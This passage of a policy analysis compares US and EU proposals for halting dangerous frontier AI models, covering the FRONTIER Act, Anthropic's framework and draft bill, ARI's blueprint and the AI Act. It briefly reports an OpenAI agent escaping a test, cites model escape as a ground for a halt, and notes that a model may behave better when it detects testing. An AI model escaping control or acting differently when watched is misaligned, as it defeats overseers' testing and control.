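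The Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral, and can also act without one. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary but not to follow the advice. Before suspending the model, the Secretary must normally give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary can explain why in writing and issue a provisional order at once. The case might then run as follows, counting from the day the company receives the order.

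| Day | Event | Limit in the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| 5 | The company applies for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| 35 | The Secretary rules against the company | Within 30 days of the application |
| 40 | The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding | Before the provisional order lapses, here on day 42 |
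| 41 | The company sues in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. | The court must set a schedule within 10 days |
| 130 | The final order lapses or the Secretary renews it | 90 days, renewable each time on a fresh finding |

In this case, the provisional order lapses on day 42, not day 45, because a ruling on the hearing starts a seven-day deadline. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the suspension would end, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts.

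Repairing the filter is probably the company's quickest way to get the order lifted. An order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. If the company fixed the filter by day 10 and applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer by day 24. The Secretary must also lift the order, or the relevant part of it, if the danger has passed.

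An order can be much narrower than a ban. It could restrict one feature or one group of users, or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards on. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid it by renaming the product.

Apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows it. If a Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, it seems that no court could ever rule on whether the evidence had justified the suspension. The Secretary picks the officer who conducts the hearing, if there is one, and makes the decision, though the government must share its evidence and bears the burden of proof. A lawsuit doesn't pause a final order, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious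 or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential test, judges look for a reasoned basis and don't decide for themselves how dangerous the model is.

The bill relies mostly on disclosure and reporting to prevent abuse of emergency orders. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, and the public sees final orders in redacted form. That may not deter an administration that wants to punish a company it dislikes. But a court that took three weeks to hear evidence would be of little use against a model that was already helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, would allow a halt only by court order.

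The definition of the trigger, "imminent catastrophic risk", needs work. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material *risk* of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that might help with a major cyberattack next year already poses a present risk. The finding also leaves out benefits, so a model could pass the IVO's test and still qualify for suspension. Companies would argue in court that the disaster itself must be imminent, but only after the first order had ended.

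The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls instead, as the government seemed to do with Anthropic's models in June, unless they relied on some other ground.

A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million per violation over a 45-day provisional order. That maximum is about 27% of average annual revenue for a company at the top tier's threshold of $5 billion over three years. The penalty would hurt the biggest companies much less. Any developer with annual revenue above $3.65 billion takes in more than $10 million a day, so it could in theory pay for one continuing violation out of sales. The stronger deterrents are probably the injunction that a court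 must grant once the government shows a violation, and prison terms of up to 10 years for people who wilfully break an order or direct others to.

### Support, and doubts about private assessors

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and has promoted it across the country, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework of its kind. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the government withdraws licences from the bad ones. Fathom takes no money from AI companies, but it is praising its own idea. The main improvement it asked for was a set of tools that let the government push a company to close gaps in its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill does not require companies to act on an IVO's recommendations, and a power to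 order specific repairs, with a modest daily fine, would partly fill that gap.

The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but predicted that it might not entirely please either safety advocates or big companies. One sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called it imperfect and "only the first step" in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Another sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed to the OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test that week. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report that incident within 72 hours, because the reporting rule covers loss of control of a frontier model even if the developer hasn't released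 it.

The bill could make assessment compulsory before there are enough assessors. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Top-tier developers would then have a year from the day the department first licensed an IVO with room for a client. If the department took the full 180 days and then immediately licensed such a firm, compulsory assessment would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. Every top-tier developer would then need an IVO, even if only one firm was licensed and it could take only one client. The bill makes no exception for a shortage, so a developer that couldn't find an IVO would be in breach and face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

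That would pressure the department to license weaker firms. Obvious candidates such as METR, which accepts computing credits from developers, may also fail the independence test. The bill lets an IVO subcontract to specialists, which would help a general auditing firm enter the market, but the specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The sponsors seem to have expected trouble, because the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. A shortage would make assessments thinner and later, but it wouldn't delay product launches, because releases don't depend on the IVO.

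Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers government review to private audits. His view matters because he co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, whose job, he said in Axios' *AI+ Government*, includes writing the party's legislative agenda on AI. There is a good case for his position because government reviewers don't depend on the developer for fees, can use classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, and would have only a handful of companies to cover.

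Supporters of private verifiers can point to CAISI's hiring problems and argue that several IVOs together are less likely than one agency to miss a problem. A politically hostile administration might also abuse direct access to a company's systems. But licensing reduces the need for government expertise less than it appears to. Someone in the Commerce Department would still have to judge whether every part of an IVO's plan was adequate, and whether a referral justified shutting down a product that millions of people use. It seems more sensible for private IVOs to review safeguards and management all year, and for government staff to run the most sensitive weapons tests.

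### Overriding state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's whistleblower protection may also survive, because it doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas.

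Courts will likely have to decide what "new" means. A state could argue that a duty its law imposed before Congress acted isn't new, or that a duty identical to the federal one adds nothing. The sponsors' summary suggests they meant to displace existing state laws, but the summary isn't part of the statute.

The override covers less than the one in the June draft but lasts longer. The draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, including a California law on disclosing training data, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it. Section 9 covers only catastrophic risk and has no expiry date. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and longer to hire an IVO. California's duty to publish a framework could therefore lapse a year before the federal one began. A clause keeping each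 state duty in force until its federal replacement started would fix this with almost no downside.

The sponsors argue that one national standard protects the public without making companies follow fifty sets of rules. So far the burden is smaller than that, because there are only three state laws and their text is largely the same. But other states could write different rules, and a company can't easily build a separate frontier model for each state. The federal bill would also be stronger than the laws it replaces, because it would let the federal government order a halt, which no state can do.

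Opponents want states to remain able to act when Congress won't. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told ArcaMax that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake", because the June draft turned a floor under state regulation into a federal ceiling. History supports him, since all the binding American rules on frontier safety so far have come from states. An administration that opposes regulation could also weaken enforcement by licensing few IVOs and issuing no orders, and section 9 would prevent states from filling the gap with their own laws.

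The bill gives the states something in return. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive incident and assessment reports, and could sue developers for the federal penalties even if the federal government did not act. They could not issue emergency orders.

Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. On 19 November she published an outline that would override state laws only where they protect people less than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not released bill text by late November. A federal minimum standard would answer Carson's objection, but it would remove most of what companies hope to gain, since California could still set stricter rules.

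### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Over the summer, Republican majority leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a different design. It would give AI developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a company was meeting the duty and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the government blocked a release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

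A duty of care could be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's standard. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under that test, a developer would have to use the $100 million filter that prevents $6.5 billion in expected harm, however large the model's benefits. However, Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and a developer might not find out until after an accident.

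Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Unnamed sources told the newsletter Punchbowl, in a report relayed by the financial news service Newsquawk, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished agreement on hold. Interest revived in early September after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. OpenAI publicly urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

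The revival lasted less than three weeks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns, and Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts on them. On 14 September, Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law.

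Congress also had very little time, with one week of sittings left in the House and three in the Senate before the election on 3 November, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. By 29 September both Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and January. The senators' disagreement and Trump's opposition each seem enough to explain the failure. How much Anthropic's objections mattered is harder to say, because that account relies on second-hand information from unnamed sources.

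### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced under a new number and start again in committee.

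Obernolte has been trying to beat that date. In September he hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December, perhaps with the FRONTIER Act and the other parts of the June draft combined in one bill. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation", 2026) reported that he was still hopeful in late November. The odds look poor, because even if the House passed a bill in its last weeks, the Senate would have only days to settle issues it failed to settle all summer.

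Even with the larger majorities, Democrats would still face the main obstacles, the filibuster and the veto. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A law that Trump opposes is unlikely before 2029, unless public anger or a serious accident changes many votes.

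That gives Republicans and the White House a good deal of bargaining power, and their most obvious demand is to override state laws. Democrats are moving the other way. Ted Lieu of California, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards, and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Trahan's revised outline might become the Democrats' main bill, but it isn't clear that Obernolte would keep supporting it. Democrats also have to decide who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

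There are still reasons to expect movement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure, however, mixes worries about safety with worries about electricity bills. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" because more states keep passing laws. Each new state law makes a single national standard more valuable to the companies, which may accept stricter federal rules to get it.

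## Anthropic's framework and draft bill: independent evaluators and a halt by court order

Anthropic wants a judge to decide before a model is suspended, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend it first and defend the decision afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations that includes several options for blocking a dangerous model. The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, and safety advocates attacked it within days.

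### What developers and evaluators would have to do

The framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. They must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that qualify. A laboratory that spends billions on AI research and development but sells nothing would also qualify, though it would escape most of the FRONTIER Act's duties. The lower compute threshold probably adds few companies, because a developer with that much money is likely to have passed 10^26 operations already. It would mainly extend the rules to those companies' smaller models.

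Many of the duties resemble those in state law. The main addition is a public risk report at least every six months. It would estimate the danger that remains after safeguards for every model the developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Under the framework, someone who reads only the public version should reach much the same view of the overall risk as someone who has seen everything the company knows. The framework is less strict on incident reports, allowing 15 days where New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours.

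Each developer would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models). It could also use the developer's most capable models and question the company, which would have to give "reasonable" answers.

The evaluator would then publish its own review of the risk report, assessing whether the reasoning was sound and the redactions justified, and stating whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them. This would give them some influence even if the government did nothing, since a public disagreement would embarrass the company and alert its customers.

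A company might respond by hiring whichever evaluator asks the least of it, which the framework calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests several remedies:

- A government agency could rate evaluators, for instance on the rigour of their published reasoning.
- The agency could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.
- Developers could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one client for its fee.

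Random assignment and pooled funding would be the most effective measures, because together they remove the reward for leniency. Ratings would be less effective because catastrophes are rare. An agency can judge how well an evaluator argues, but it would have few outcomes to show whether the evaluator was right. The framework offers all three as possibilities, along with licensing, but requires none of them.

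### A menu for blocking a model

In its June summary of the proposals, Anthropic called for a power to block or deter dangerous deployments that went beyond both current law and the bills then before Congress. The framework itself offers options for designing one. A government agency would review the published reports and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
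2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market.

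The framework adds three safeguards against overreach, which legislators could combine. The first would require the agency to sue for any remedy, except that in an emergency it could impose a temporary one, subject to a court upholding it within a set period. The second would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. The third would require it to treat equally capable models alike and would give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions.

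The first three violations are fairly easy to prove, because an agency doesn't have to measure the danger to show that a report is missing. The fourth depends on someone else's conclusion. If government scientists found that a model gives real help with a pathogen, but the developer and a competent evaluator with full access had both judged it safe, an agency bound by the second safeguard could not act on its own scientists' evidence. It would have to claim that the evaluator was unqualified or had been denied information, which might be untrue. The restriction stops an official from inventing a danger to punish a company. Adding a documented finding by government testers as a fifth ground would keep most of that protection and let the agency act on such evidence. The framework comes close to this by suggesting that government evaluators might eventually replace private ones.

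### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Amodei defends a blocking power by comparing frontier models with cars, drugs and aircraft, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He prefers an approach like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator. The government could test AI models through an agency, or it could authorize and inspect private organisations that test them, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

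The comparison with aviation holds in some important ways. In each industry, a few companies build the product at great expense, and a single design reaches so many people that one flaw can do harm in many places. Aviation also shows the risks of private inspection. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft, and it left Boeing to review much of the flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. That history supports the framework's concern with who chooses and pays the evaluator.

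The FAA, which Amodei holds up as an example, approves a new type of aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in it, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets published standards. Anthropic's framework has no equivalent step. A developer would publish its system card when it released the model, and the evaluator's review of the next risk report might come months later. The government would then have to establish a violation. The FAA can also ground aircraft by emergency order without asking a court first, as it did with the 737 MAX. Anthropic's proposals are weaker than the FAA's system on both points, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are closer to it.

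Other differences come from the technology. Aviation standards draw on a century of accidents, whereas AI testers don't yet agree on what counts as a hardened computer network. An AI model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, which an aircraft can't do. Aircraft certification mainly guards against accidents, while much of the danger from AI comes from people who misuse a model that works as designed. An airline can keep a grounded aircraft out of service, but nobody can recall model weights once they are public. These differences suggest that a pass in an AI test deserves less trust than an FAA certificate, and that safety has to depend more on security and monitoring after release.

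Amodei writes that AI systems may, perhaps relatively soon, look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and that governments might then need stronger measures. He gives the example of severe biological risk, where attackers would have a large advantage over defenders.

### The October draft bill

The leaked bill keeps the framework's basic structure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and send incident reports to the Commerce Department. Evaluators would register with the department and assess each company periodically. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

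CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the steps the draft bill would require to stop a model. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

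The figure of 50 deaths refers to the size of the disaster that the model threatens to cause, so a court could act before anyone was hurt. Some headlines gave the mistaken impression that 50 people would have to die first. It would still be hard to persuade a judge that a disaster on that scale was imminent.

According to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would have to present a detailed case of its own at the hearing, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A sensible judge would probably consider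 it anyway, since that danger is the reason for the request. But a company's lawyers would point to the omission, and the bill could easily be amended to include this harm.

The draft is narrower than the June text in at least five ways:

- It requires an imminent danger, whereas the framework would let the agency act on a "significant risk" or on a procedural violation such as a missing evaluation.
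- Automated AI research was one of the framework's four risks, but it is not among the three grounds for a halt.
- The framework allowed for temporary emergency remedies before a court ruled. The draft makes the department go to court first.
- Evaluators would certify themselves. The framework had suggested licensing, ratings and random assignment.
- The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the framework.

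The last point is the hardest for Anthropic to defend, because the draft bill does not meet the company's own condition. A company spokesperson nevertheless told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

The draft is stronger in a few places. It would let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, and require a report when a model escapes containment and gets into outside systems. Hashim also considers its rules on company security and the risks of automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

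### Court order or agency order

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, proposed a third arrangement in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let senior federal officials halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it asked in time, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit.

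| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | ARI's blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger that justifies a halt | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same scale, but imminent and from three sources only | Present or imminent severe harm, with no figure |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A senior official, then a court |
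| When the halt can begin | Immediately | When the judge orders it | Immediately |
| Longest halt without going to court | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | None | 72 hours |
| How closely a court checks the government's case | Lightly, and only after a final order | Fully, with no deference | For "substantial evidence" |
| Who else may halt a model for this reason | No other federal official | No other federal body, and no state | States may set stricter rules |

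The FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of disaster than Anthropic's draft because it includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would not meet any of the three grounds in Anthropic's draft, no matter how many people it put at risk.

Federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or two, sometimes without hearing the other side. But the department would first have to assemble technical evidence that could hold up in a hearing where the court does not defer to the department, and the judge would have to understand that evidence. If this took ten days, the model would stay in use the whole time under Anthropic's draft, while either of the other plans would allow it to be shut off sooner.

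A rough calculation shows when those ten days matter. Suppose that halting a model costs the company and its users $100 million a day, that half of all emergency orders are justified, and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing a disaster. Halting the model immediately rather than ten days later then costs an extra $1 billion and prevents a disaster in about 4.8% of cases, half of the 9.6% chance that builds up over ten days. That is worth the cost only if the disaster would do more than about $21 billion in damage, equivalent to roughly 1,600 deaths at $13 million per life. If the daily chance were 10%, the threshold would be about $3 billion.

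On these assumptions, waiting for a judge is reasonable when the danger is close to the legal minimum of 50 casualties, but reckless when the model might help start a pandemic. A law could allow immediate orders only for the largest dangers and require going to court first for the rest, though none of the three plans does this.

The calculation leaves out the risk of political abuse, which is the best argument for involving a court. An official who can close a company's main product for 45 days has a good deal of power over that company, even if he never does so. ARI says the Trump administration is already regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. A 72-hour limit would greatly reduce that power without leaving a dangerous model running while the case is argued. "Substantial evidence" is a fairly lenient test in American law, but the government would at least have to produce its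 evidence within days. ARI's design would also need the FRONTIER Act's ban on issuing a second order on the same facts. Otherwise an official could let each order lapse and issue another.

ARI's plan also differs on who inspects developers. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first, partly modeled on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers would join them only in areas where an official had certified that enough competent firms existed. Companies' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would set minimum safety standards that it could raise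 but never lower.

This scheme addresses the shortage of assessors that threatens the FRONTIER Act, and it puts into practice the safeguards that Anthropic's framework only suggested. But it depends on the government hiring scarce experts quickly, and CAISI has struggled to match the companies' pay. The revenue cap would also be hard to set in such a small market. With five developers of similar size, even a verifier that worked for all of them would get a fifth of its income from each. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review but would also let opponents wait for it to expire.

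### The objections and Anthropic's answers

The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* objected that a company the bill would regulate had written it. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* added that evaluators would have a conflict of interest if the laboratories paid them. Anthropic answered that these were "sensible policies" it had promoted openly since June. Companies often draft bills, and OpenAI and Google have published blueprints of their own, so authorship alone is weak evidence of whether the bill favors Anthropic. The changes Anthropic made between June and October are better evidence. It dropped or weakened the parts that would have made it easier for the government to stop a model, and added protection from state law. The FRONTIER Act also seems to let developers pay their evaluators, but it would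 at least license the evaluation firms.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The charge is fairly weak given the thresholds. A challenger with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, and an evaluator's fee would be a small expense for a company above the thresholds. Incumbents might gain more from escaping state regulation, but any other developer would benefit from that too.

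Coverage of internal use is less clear. The June framework would require reports on internal models only if they were substantially riskier than the public ones, and the fourth violation it lists concerns models "as deployed". The October draft would let a court halt internal use. But Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the draft is still weaker than some existing state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covers. If a federal law ended the states' quarterly summaries of internal risk, officials could know less about models that companies have not released.

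The government would also have weak powers to obtain documents. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, thinks the draft gives auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does. But in remarks collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he calls the provision undercooked and says it has problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If a company could challenge the auditor's access in court, the evidence might arrive too late. Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory may be the government's only source of information from inside it. The Commerce Department would then have to prove its own case to a sceptical judge while relying on that evaluator for evidence.

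Bullock's overall view of the draft is more favourable than most. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic deserved credit for going further than other leading developers. He also thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules and makes emergency shutdowns much harder. He accepts that someone who cares about safety might limit those powers if they didn't trust the President to use them fairly. He is more critical of the draft on licensing, because he expects that without it auditors will compete to offer laboratories the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

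Calvin wrote that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry" and that it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. His argument rests on state courts' existing power to order a defendant to stop dangerous conduct. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. Anthropic's draft would bar states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so it could defeat such a request. The states may lose anyway, since no court has yet granted an order of this kind, but the draft would rule out these orders before anyone knew whether states could win them.

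Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite the section on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough". In his full statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino says the new version will make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

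He said the bar for using the blocking power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it, but that the power needs protection against abuse. He compared it with the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. American labour officials can ask a judge for an immediate order against an imminent danger, and the judge can grant one for up to five days without hearing the employer. Mowshowitz replied that the harm from a workplace accident is limited, whereas losing control of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. Still, a system that requires going to court first can be quick if the law explicitly provides for it. Anthropic could copy the workplace rule and let the judge order a halt for a few days on the department's evidence alone.

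Cimino also said the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That appears to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. If he is right, the government could still halt a model by the same method it used against Anthropic in June, and the draft would give the company less protection from political interference than critics of the draft assume.

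He promised further proposals on evaluators, incident reports and ways for the government to slow the whole industry when the risks justify it. In early November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Bullock expects bills in the coming months to place auditors inside the companies and to go well beyond Anthropic's text.

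## The EU AI Act: powers to evaluate, restrict and withdraw a model

The European Union already has the powers over dangerous models that the American bills would create. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can demand information from a developer, test its model and tell it to take the model off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

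### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same systems as "foundation model". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

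The Act also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. There is no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. That gives the Commission more room for judgment than an American official would have under the FRONTIER Act, but leaves companies less certain how severe a harm must be to count.

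A provider (roughly, a developer that puts a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, it can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a company that had trained a model inefficiently might show that the model performed far below the leading ones on standard tests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

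The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can itself raise or lower the threshold when technology changes, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows only increases.

### What providers have to do

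Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
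- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

No official has to approve a model before its release. The provider runs the tests and judges the results, much as it does under the American state laws. The main difference is what the Commission can do if it disagrees with the provider.

### The Commission's powers in order

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider has underestimated how much its new model would help a hacker. The Act gives the Commission these powers:

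1. Under Article 91, it can require documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts. The provider has to give access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
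3. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is also meant to end existing use. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure.

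The Commission doesn't need a judge's permission to use these powers. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Companies therefore have less protection than under Anthropic's draft bill.

The wording of the withdrawal power is surprisingly loose. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission demand risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can demand withdrawal without that condition, as long as this is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want good evidence before upholding such a drastic step.

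The power covers only the European market, so the Commission can't stop a company from training a model or selling it elsewhere. Articles 91 to 93 also don't provide for a provisional order like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### A fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is

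0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

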